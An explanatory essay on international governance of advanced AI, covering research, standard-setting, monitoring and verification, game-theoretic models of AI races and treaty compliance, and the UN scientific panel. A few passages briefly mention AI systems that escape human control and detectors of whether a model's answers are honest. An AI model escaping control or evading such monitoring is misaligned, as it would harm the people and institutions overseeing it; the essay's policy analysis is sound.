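# Why governing advanced AI may need international research, standard-setting, monitoring and verification

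## The four functions and how they differ

International AI governance is the set of agreements, organisations, technical standards and working practices that governments and companies use to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Many proposals start from a model organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep their promises not to build nuclear weapons, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts assess climate science. Starting from functions is often clearer. A function is a job that governance has to get done, whichever organisation does it, and four recur in the proposals: research, standard-setting, monitoring and verification. The argument for governing advanced AI internationally rests largely on the claim that the world needs all four and that states acting alone cannot perform them well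 enough.

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means highly capable, general-purpose AI systems at or near the leading edge at a given time. That edge moves quickly. Developers have roughly doubled the computing power ("compute") they use for training every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only a few companies have the means to keep up. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so any rule for "advanced" systems needs regular revision.

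### One rule, followed through the four functions

Suppose that a group of states wants to regulate all AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Before releasing such a model, developers would have to test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. This concern has a real basis, since Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve foundational problems in synthetic biology.

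Research means producing and assessing knowledge that many countries can use. It draws on access to models, computing time, laboratory work, earlier studies and the judgement of specialists, who in this case would include virologists as well as computer scientists. Teams from several countries may run new experiments together, or a panel may assess existing evidence, as the IPCC does. This work produces findings with a stated degree of confidence, and sometimes new methods of measurement. For the biological rule, researchers would need to establish how much a model adds to what a novice can already find with a search engine, which steps of the work it helps with, and whether compute is a decent proxy for that ability. The findings would not be binding. Ho and colleagues suggest that a scientific commission on AI could adopt the IPCC's aim of being relevant to policy without prescribing it.

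A standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure, build, test or manage something. Its writers start from research findings, add engineering experience and the interests of their employers and governments, and negotiate the text. For the biological rule, the text would have to set the threshold at which the duty begins, say 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) in training. It would also have to specify the tasks in the test, the score that counts as dangerous help, who may run the test and what records they must keep.

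Research can narrow these choices. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a working group on capabilities and risks that would seek an agreed definition of risk and suggest possible thresholds. But setting a threshold still requires a political decision, because a lower one catches more dangerous models but also burdens more harmless ones. Standards also don't bind anyone by themselves. Compliance with the standards of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, for example, is voluntary unless national law or the international Radio Regulations require it, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024).

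Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about capabilities, incidents, computing power and conduct. This information includes notices of new training runs, chip sales, electricity use at data centres, test scores, and reports of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Analysts sort the information, look for trends and report on the current situation. Under the biological rule, they would keep a list of models near or above the threshold, track how biology scores change between generations of models, and log attempts at misuse. They might find that a model trained with half the threshold compute scores higher than several models above the threshold. The rule would then need changing, even though nobody had broken it or made a false statement.

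Verification begins with a declaration. A company might state that it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ran the agreed test on it in March, and found a score below the limit. The verifier checks that statement against evidence and reports that it is true, that it is false, or that the evidence does not settle the matter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to what another has done, and includes the application of specified safety tests among the things a verifier might attest to. In this example, the verifier would need to check that the compute figure is right, that the test followed the protocol, and that the company tested the same model it released. States may also want to know whether the company has other large models that it never declared, which is harder to verify because no document from the company can prove that something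 does not exist.

A verifier could confirm all of this and the model could still be dangerous, because the test was poor. Better inspection would not fix that, since the fault would be in the research or the standard. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly, and that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much about it to an outsider. The Board thinks outsiders could check compliance with a testing protocol, as well as the amount and rough location of compute, now or in the near future.

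### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Readers most often confuse monitoring with verification, partly because the same instrument can serve both. An analyst who wants to know how fast AI computing is growing can use the readings from a data centre's power meter as they are. A rival state that wants to check a declared training run against the same readings first needs reason to believe that nobody tampered with the meter. Rough, partial and voluntary data are often good enough for monitoring, since a ten per cent error in a chip count seldom hides a trend, but verification requires evidence that a distrustful party can accept. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) places much of verification's value in settings where trust is still developing.

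The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting scheme that involves monitoring followed by verification. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the notice would be added to a register, which is monitoring. The company that rents out the computing power would then verify that the notice is accurate before granting access. The Board warns that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

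Technical and policy communities often use the same terms with different meanings, as Anja Kaspersen noted at a panel on AI testing covered in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?*. To a software engineer, verification usually means checking that a program meets its specification, which the program's author can do. In arms control, the word implies that a second party with reasons for doubt does the checking.

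Enforcement, which is separate from all four functions, means imposing consequences after a breach is confirmed. A regulator might fine the company that skipped the biological test, a cloud provider might cut off its computing power, or other states might refuse to import its products. The body that establishes a breach need not be the one that responds to it. The IAEA reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which has enforcement powers that the agency lacks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states against its safety standards and cannot punish any of them, but US authorities can bar a non-compliant country's flights from American airspace, as the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination notes. Some of the chip designs that the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses could combine verification and enforcement by both reporting a forbidden computation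 and blocking it.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, includes feedback from its consultations that treaty obligations would have to come before any institutions for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that nobody had yet made the case for such institutions. That order is plainly right for enforcement, since there can be no breach without an obligation. It is less clearly right for monitoring, because governments can collect incident reports and count chips without a treaty, and what they learn may help them decide whether they want one. Verification falls somewhere in between. A company can invite outsiders to check a voluntary declaration, but a state that wants to inspect another state's data centres needs an agreement to do so.

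### Where the list of four comes from

The fourfold list condenses longer ones. One of the most detailed comes from Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities and institutes, who published it in July 2023. They began with aims that international action might achieve, derived eight functions from them, and then sketched four institutions to carry out those functions. They group the first four functions in the table below under research, development and diffusion, and the other four under international rulemaking and enforcement. The middle columns show whether they judged that each function serves each aim, and the last column relates the function to the fourfold list.

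| Function in Ho and colleagues | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk | Place in the fourfold list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | No | No | Maybe | No | Research |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Research |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Outside |
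| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Outside |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Standard-setting |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No | Standard-setting |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Monitoring and verification |
| Control inputs (models, compute, data) | No | No | Maybe | Yes | Mostly outside |

No function serves every aim, which partly supports the view that governance needs several at once. Monitoring compliance is rated "Yes" only for managing geopolitical risk, because some states gain by undercutting each other's rules and a written standard does not let them check whether others are complying. Safety research is rated no higher than "Maybe", because an international project is worth having only if it speeds up safety work or spreads the results more widely, and it might draw researchers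 away from the leading companies.

Some of the table's entries are debatable. Standard-setting gets a "No" for spreading beneficial technology, yet Ho and colleagues also argue that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules, and that help in meeting international standards could widen access to advanced AI. They count those gains under harmonisation, so the first column alone understates how much standards can help spread AI's benefits.

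The table has no separate row for verification. Ho and colleagues define the monitoring of compliance as audits, evaluations, certificates and licences, and they describe forms of monitoring that vary in intrusiveness. In the least intrusive, governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a more intrusive form, an international body examines whether each country has adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether it applies them. In the most intrusive, inspectors would find and enter large data centres. Self-reporting involves no verification, while inspection is almost entirely verification. Treating monitoring and verification as separate functions shows how much more a state concedes by admitting inspectors than by reporting on itself.

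The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, divides the field differently. It groups 49 proposals for new AI bodies under seven institutional models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, coordination of policy and regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and distribution of benefits or access. Research appears twice, as assessment and as joint technical work. Monitoring and verification appear mainly as tools of enforcement, alongside bans, export-control lists and licences. That is reasonable in a study of institutions, where the IAEA is the leading example, but it gives less space to monitoring that isn't tied to a prohibition.

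The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI listed seven functions in its interim report of December 2023 and ranked them by institutional "hardness". Horizon-scanning and scientific consensus are at the soft end, and reporting and peer review, then norm elaboration, compliance and accountability, are at the hard end. Its final report is closer to the four functions discussed here. The body did not recommend creating an AI agency for the time being, but it listed possible tasks for a future one, including setting safety standards, monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and, separately, verifying compliance with international obligations.

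States have since acted on the less binding functions. In August 2025 the United Nations adopted a resolution forming an International Scientific Panel on AI, which grew out of the advisory body's recommendations, according to Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). *AI Global Governance* (2024), by the civil society groups Global Partners Digital and ECNL, had also urged prioritising scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination from among the functions in the interim report.

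Two further lists also have four functions, but not the same four. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination lists scientific consensus; norm-setting; regulatory coordination, monitoring and enforcement; and the needs of developing countries. It adds that the functions must be closely linked and reinforce one another. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes scientific understanding, norms and standards, shared benefits, and collective security. Research and standard-setting are common to the lists, while the other functions depend on what the analyst wants to find out. Separating monitoring from verification suits the question of whether states can rely on each other's promises about dangerous AI. Someone asking how poorer countries will come to use the technology would divide the functions differently.

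Access to AI is the largest omission from the list of four functions. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that none of the 100 leading computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, and shared research or common standards would not by themselves put one there. Access also matters to the other functions, since Ho and colleagues speculate that states might accept monitoring in exchange for it.

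Emergency response is also not among the four functions. A monitoring body could learn that someone was using a model to design a pathogen but lack the authority and staff to intervene. Controlling inputs overlaps with monitoring when it means tracking chips, but withholding chips is a separate function. In 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already using export controls to restrict China's access to certain AI chips and chip-making equipment.

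## Whether national action is enough

Most regulation is national. A government that worries about advanced AI can already pass laws, send inspectors into its own data centres and let its courts award damages. The argument for adding international functions concerns the effects that such a government has little reason, or little power, to deal with. It has four premises:

1. Harms from advanced AI cross borders, so a country can suffer from a system it had no part in building or approving.
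2. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is a public good. Every country can use it, whoever paid for it, so each country spends less on it than would be best for all of them together.
3. Rival companies and states may cut safety to keep pace with one another.
4. Rules that differ between countries slow the spread of AI's benefits.

If the premises hold, states have reason to share research, agree on standards, and monitor and verify one another's compliance. The evidence for these premises is uneven, and only the claim about racing has a developed literature of models and experiments.

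### Costs and benefits that cross borders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who didn't take part in the decision. Ho and colleagues argue that AI creates externalities across borders because people can use AI products from abroad, and because accidents or misuse can do damage far from where they begin. They infer that national regulation may be ineffective even inside the country that adopts it, since AI products and harms can still arrive from countries with looser rules.

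In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and helped defenders patch the affected systems (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). Because this software runs in many countries, a careless developer with the same model could have exposed users in all of them.

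*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites two older examples from biology: the influenza epidemic of 1977–1978, whose virus probably came from a research laboratory, and an anthrax outbreak that a Soviet weapons laboratory caused in the city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax seldom spreads from person to person as influenza does, so the damage at Sverdlovsk stayed local. Many AI harms stay local too. A biased hiring system mostly hurts people who live under the government that allowed it, and that government can correct it. The premise that AI harms cross borders is therefore strong for cyberattacks, pathogens and systems that escape control, but weak for many other harms. Even in the dangerous cases, the support comes from demonstrated capabilities and from other technologies, not from a record of cross-border damage by AI.

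To illustrate the public-good argument with invented numbers, suppose a method for detecting a dangerous ability costs 6 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five countries. Together they would gain 20, but none of them would pay 6 to get 4. The degree of underfunding varies, however. A large country that valued the method at 7 would pay for it alone, and companies have their own reasons to fund safety work, since faulty products drive customers away.

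*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), simulates a leading country that slows its own development and spends heavily on safety while a following country runs its programme to completion. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent if the follower relies on its own, slower safety research, and 35 per cent if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. These figures come from a scenario in which one country's unrestrained development carries a 75 per cent risk, so the difference between them is more informative than their levels. Nobody in this literature has measured how far countries' actual spending on safety research falls short.

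The claim about differing rules has the weakest support. Ho and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to export, perhaps because of compliance costs or fear of misuse or the theft of proprietary information, but they do not estimate how much trade this reluctance prevents. They also list poor internet access, scarce computing power and a lack of trained people as obstacles, and a common standard would remove none of these.

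### Racing, and what rivals should know about each other

The simplest account of racing is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, a country that pauses alone loses security, so both push safety down to the lowest workable level. But the formula leaves catastrophe out of what states care about, so states in this model naturally neglect it.

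*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI that can end in disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

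If every team knows every team's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is only 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 90%.

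If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. In the intermediate case each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams cut the most. Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and capability range | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
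|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but it is unrealistic as a policy because companies know a good deal about themselves. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Telling everyone how capable their rivals are increases the danger when skill counts for much more than corner-cutting (a high μ), but reduces it when skill counts for less and the rivals are not bitter enemies. Extra competitors usually raise the danger. For example, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 60 per cent.

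The result about information depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by adding luck, so that a small lead only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. In their model, publishing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly settles it. Better information might have slowed the race to build the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had warned of a German bomb, later said that he would have done nothing to support an American one had he known that Germany would fail.

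These findings count against simple calls for transparency. A public league table of model capabilities may show two rivals that they are almost equally capable, which is the most dangerous thing for them to learn in a decisive race. Evidence that a rival is keeping to agreed safety rules bears on *s* rather than on Δ, and it could help teams hold to an agreement that is safer than what each would choose alone. Armstrong and colleagues note that such agreements need trust, which secrecy makes harder to build.

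Warnings about danger often also reveal progress. In Ding's model, a laboratory that publishes verified evidence of a danger helps defenders act, but also lets a competitor infer that the laboratory may be ahead. The competitor then sometimes speeds up. More advanced laboratories lose more when this happens, so they withhold warnings more often. Adding a confidential channel makes public warnings less likely to have this effect. There is some evidence that companies do respond to signals of progress. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding does not claim that Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's plans, since public records cannot establish whether it did. The model also finds that if a laboratory's only benefit from a warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt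 it too, the warnings it chooses to give lower the overall risk, even though some of them cause the competitor to speed up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave like the players in these models. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but behaviour at 60 and 90 per cent did not differ significantly. A later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. The evidence on falling behind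 is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect of race position was barely significant in one of the two fullest statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment contains no externality, and none of them answered to a cabinet or a board.

Rivalry does not always produce a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both expect losing control to do enough harm, each pauses out of self-interest, without a treaty. If they expect little harm and are close in capability, both race. There are two less comfortable cases in between. In one, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other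 will cheat. Verification would help most in this case. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about laggards, finding that a lagging state holds off using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate.

Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for states to pause out of self-interest, though that room is growing as concern about AI rises. In their model, states respond to how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Credible shared research could therefore make states more or less likely to pause, depending on its findings, even without inspections.

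### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose that states have agreed not to train models above some threshold. A state gains *g* if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses *L* if others catch it, which happens with probability *p*. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating brings an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*g* and an expected loss of *pL*. The state complies when

*pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

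With *g* = 10 and *L* = 30, the chance of detection must be at least 0.25.

Each function affects a different part of this inequality. If monitoring flags 60 per cent of hidden projects and inspectors confirm half of those, *p* is 0.30, which is high enough to deter the state from hiding a project. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Function | What changes in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
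| Research | Findings that the forbidden system would endanger its own builder halve *g* to 5 | The *p* needed falls from 0.25 to 0.14 |
| Standard-setting | A vague text lets the state argue its way out of one confirmed case in three | *p* falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and cheating pays |
| Monitoring | Analysts flag only 40 per cent of hidden projects | *p* falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and cheating pays |
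| Verification | Inspectors confirm 70 per cent of flagged projects | *p* rises from 0.30 to 0.42 |
| Enforcement (outside the four functions) | Other states will impose a loss of only 10 | The *p* needed rises from 0.25 to 0.50 |

The effects of monitoring, verification and clear standards multiply here, so a serious weakness in any one can make the others ineffective. They cannot replace enforcement. If a state faces no consequences when caught, *L* is zero and only inspection that is certain to catch it deters it.

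False accusations make compliance harder to secure. If an innocent state suffers the same loss with probability *q*, its expected loss from complying is *qL*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*. In the example, a *q* of 0.1 raises the required detection probability from 0.25 to 0.325. Accurate verification therefore supports compliance by reducing false accusations as well as by catching violations.

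*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a lagging competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader can stop sharing when it finds a breach, the competitor's loss of that knowledge becomes part of *L*. This loss does not require sanctions or an outside body to impose it.

By the same arithmetic, national action might be enough if a state's own intelligence services already make detection more likely than the level needed. The state would then have no use for foreign inspectors. Few countries have such services, however, and a state that relies on secret sources may be unable to show the others its evidence. The hardest case is a race in which cheating could bring a decisive lead. With *g* at 300 and *L* still at 30, the chance of detection would have to be 91 per cent. The inequality would also be a poor guide to what a frightened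 government does, because it assumes a single decision by a state that knows all the odds.

### How long an agreement could last

Gan's paper applies the same reasoning to a pause in frontier AI and adds a timeline. In its scenario, two countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Ideas picked up from the leader supply 81 per cent of its initial progress, and its own research supplies the rest. If the follower secretly restarts capability research during the pause, it has fewer of the leader's ideas left to pick up as it closes the gap. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up if the leader keeps to the pause, and the leader has that long to notice and respond.

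On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a breakout is detected in time, both countries race. In the compliance inequality, *g* is therefore 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and *L* is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout. At that level of detection, however, a secret programme launched anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that wants near-certain detection needs much more monitoring than one that only wants to deter cheating.

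Monitoring costs money, and each country will pay for it only out of what it gains by cooperating. Gan's condition for an agreement is that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either country's gain from the pause. Write *w* for the response time in months and η for the cost of monitoring intense enough to expect one finding a month. With the payoffs above, the condition is

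ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≤ 1.5/η.

The left side is the monitoring needed for deterrence, which grows as *w* shrinks, and the right side is the most monitoring each country will buy. At Gan's cost of η = 27, the two sides are equal when *w* is 6.89 months.

The response time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, which has diminishing returns, doubles every twelve. A secret programme that starts later therefore begins from the same capability but has more hardware. The follower's catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, even though neither country has broken the agreement by then and the visible gap between them has not changed.

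So month 18.9 is the last point at which both countries would still pay for enough monitoring, *given these inputs*. It does not predict when a real treaty would collapse. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the date shifts a great deal when the inputs do:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
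| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower, still six months behind, has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The game treats the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive, but in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The timing of the overtaking therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The game's payoffs also assume milder risks than the simulation, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent from racing and 2.3 per cent from a full pause. With those figures, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not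 credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The direction of the effect is more certain than any of the dates. As long as hardware accumulates, breaches must be detected sooner as the pause goes on. Finding one within ten months is good enough at the start but too late a year in. Negotiators could tighten the detection standard on a schedule or agree to a shorter pause. A limit on new chips would also slow the accumulation, though Gan does not model one. Even then, success isn't assured, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome of the game whenever cooperation is one.

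### Domestic law and liability

National governments have courts, police and the power to compel a company to hand over documents, which no international body has. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so the governments that host them can address most of the danger directly. They can require tests before release and revise the rules when models change, without foreign approval. Liability also gives developers that expect to pay for harm a reason to look for dangers no regulator has thought of. A country with a large market can require foreign firms to follow its rules as a condition of selling there. On this view, spending years negotiating a treaty delays action that a legislature could take sooner.

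Gan's simulation gives the argument some numerical support. In it, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months and uses the time for safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. A mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27 per cent. If most of the benefit comes from the leader's own restraint, the treaty seems to add very little.

That result assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its programme, perhaps because it can then defend against the other's systems. If instead the follower's programme runs to completion, a unilateral pause by the leader leaves the risk at 94 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a full race. A unilateral pause also cannot last more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake, whereas a mutual one can. Two years of mutual restraint lower the risk to 7 per cent under the first assumption but only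 to 79 per cent under the second, so a treaty could still leave a high risk.

The design of domestic rules matters as much as the choice to have them. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own systems, considered alone, from 75 to 65 per cent. With a foreign rival racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. A rule that fixes capability research at 5 per cent of compute and safety at 25 per cent for the whole period lowers the global chance to 41 per cent. A government acting alone can therefore do a lot of good, but it needs monitoring to know what its rivals are doing.

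Liability may well be enough for harms of ordinary size when the victims and developers live under the same law. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so the threat of damages does little to deter the largest disasters. It also does little to deter a foreign developer with no assets in the country, or someone who misuses a model and disappears.

One objection to national restraint is also a reason to make restraint international. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The first two complaints apply to any moratorium, but the third applies only if China does not stop too, and it would be much weaker if each government could check that the other had stopped.

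### Resilience as the better investment

Another objection is that national rules and treaties both focus on the wrong thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour a broad set of defences that goes beyond aligning models and stopping their spread. They call resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks, the most neglected of these defences. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities, which would leave time to adapt.

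There are good reasons to invest in national resilience. Patching software protects against attacks designed by any country's AI model, as well as by human attackers. Spare hospital capacity helps in both natural and engineered epidemics. A government can pay for these measures today, and their benefits don't depend on other countries signing or obeying an agreement. Better defences remain useful if a treaty fails, whereas money spent on inspectors would bring little return. Resilience also weakens the racing argument, because a country that can absorb a rival's mistakes has less to fear from coming second.

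Others agree that preparing society for AI is neglected. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes a public conversation that is ambitious and concrete about building capable systems and aligning them, but includes little about preparing society to absorb them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares the task to making electricity safe enough for a child to use, which took many layers of protection. The foundation is not a neutral source, because OpenAI has an interest in society adapting to AI rather than slowing it down. Neglect alone also does not prove that an extra dollar would do more good here than elsewhere. That depends on whether the defences work, which varies by hazard.

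Resilience measures work rather well against software vulnerabilities, but even there defenders needed somebody to tell them where the flaws were. In Ding's model, the protective measure follows a verified warning, and nobody patches without one. Resilience therefore draws on monitoring and shared research, often from abroad. It is also partly a public good, since a country with weak disease surveillance endangers its neighbours. Preparation may do too little against a system that has escaped human control, or a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

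The disagreement is largely about speed. If institutions set the pace, societies can build most of their defences as problems appear, and binding limits on development look premature. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, societies may not have time. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. They report that AI agents cannot yet carry out open-ended research; expert reviewers rejected the papers frontier agents produced. They also see a widening gap between such work and tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress has been rapid. They are arguing about where the next effort should go, which leaves room for international monitoring. The early warnings they want from their evaluations would be more useful if other countries could rely on them.

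### Incumbents and delay

International rules may also do harm. Testing, record-keeping and audits cost a small developer roughly as much as a large one, so they are a greater burden on the small one. The largest companies also have the staff to sit on the committees that draft the rules. A bad national rule harms one country, and its neighbours can see the harm and choose differently. That comparison is lost when the rule is global, and changing the rule takes another round of negotiation.

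Delaying the use of AI also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They ask how regulators could speed up drug testing instead of assuming it must take years. International bodies that copied the most cautious national practice would spread such barriers to countries that had avoided them.

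Narrow rules partly address this concern. A compute threshold set at the frontier exempts almost every small developer, and a test for help with biological weapons has no bearing on AI in cars or legal advice. A common standard can even favour smaller firms, because one set of tests costs less than a different set for each export market. But as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold tends to cover more developers unless someone keeps raising it, and incumbents may prefer to leave it unchanged.

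The objection and the safety argument conflict over competition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors usually means less danger, so a rule that drove out small rivals would improve safety by reducing competition. The model leaves out the harm that concentrated control over AI would do to everyone else, and a government that acts on the model's results has to weigh that harm separately.

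## Shared research on AI's benefits and dangers

In the models of racing, states decide whether to hold back based partly on how dangerous they think advanced AI is. Shared research can give states a common basis for those beliefs. It takes two forms: expert assessment of existing studies, and joint technical research that produces new evidence or tools.

Assessing AI's benefits and dangers costs little because it relies on published papers, data that companies choose to release, and the time of experts from enough fields and countries to notice what a narrower group would miss. It produces estimates of risk, explanations of why experts disagree, and lists of unanswered questions. Governments in poorer countries can also learn from it which uses of AI have worked in conditions like their own.

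Technical research needs access to AI models, computing power and engineers, and for some hazards a biology laboratory. For example, a team might want to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is honest. The team would need internal data that most leading companies keep secret and that it can't get by typing questions into a chatbot. Technical research can produce detectors, test methods and safeguards, or trial results on whether a medical tool helps nurses who work in Kinyarwanda. This gives assessors evidence they would not otherwise have.

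### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes itself as the first global scientific body on AI. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. According to the Inquirer, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel.

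The members come from 37 countries. The United States and China, which together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, have two members each, as does Germany. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The resolution asks the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research, so the panel runs no experiments. The panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and may add shorter thematic briefs. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons or the military side of chemical and biological misuse, although military rivalry is one of the main reasons states might race to develop AI.

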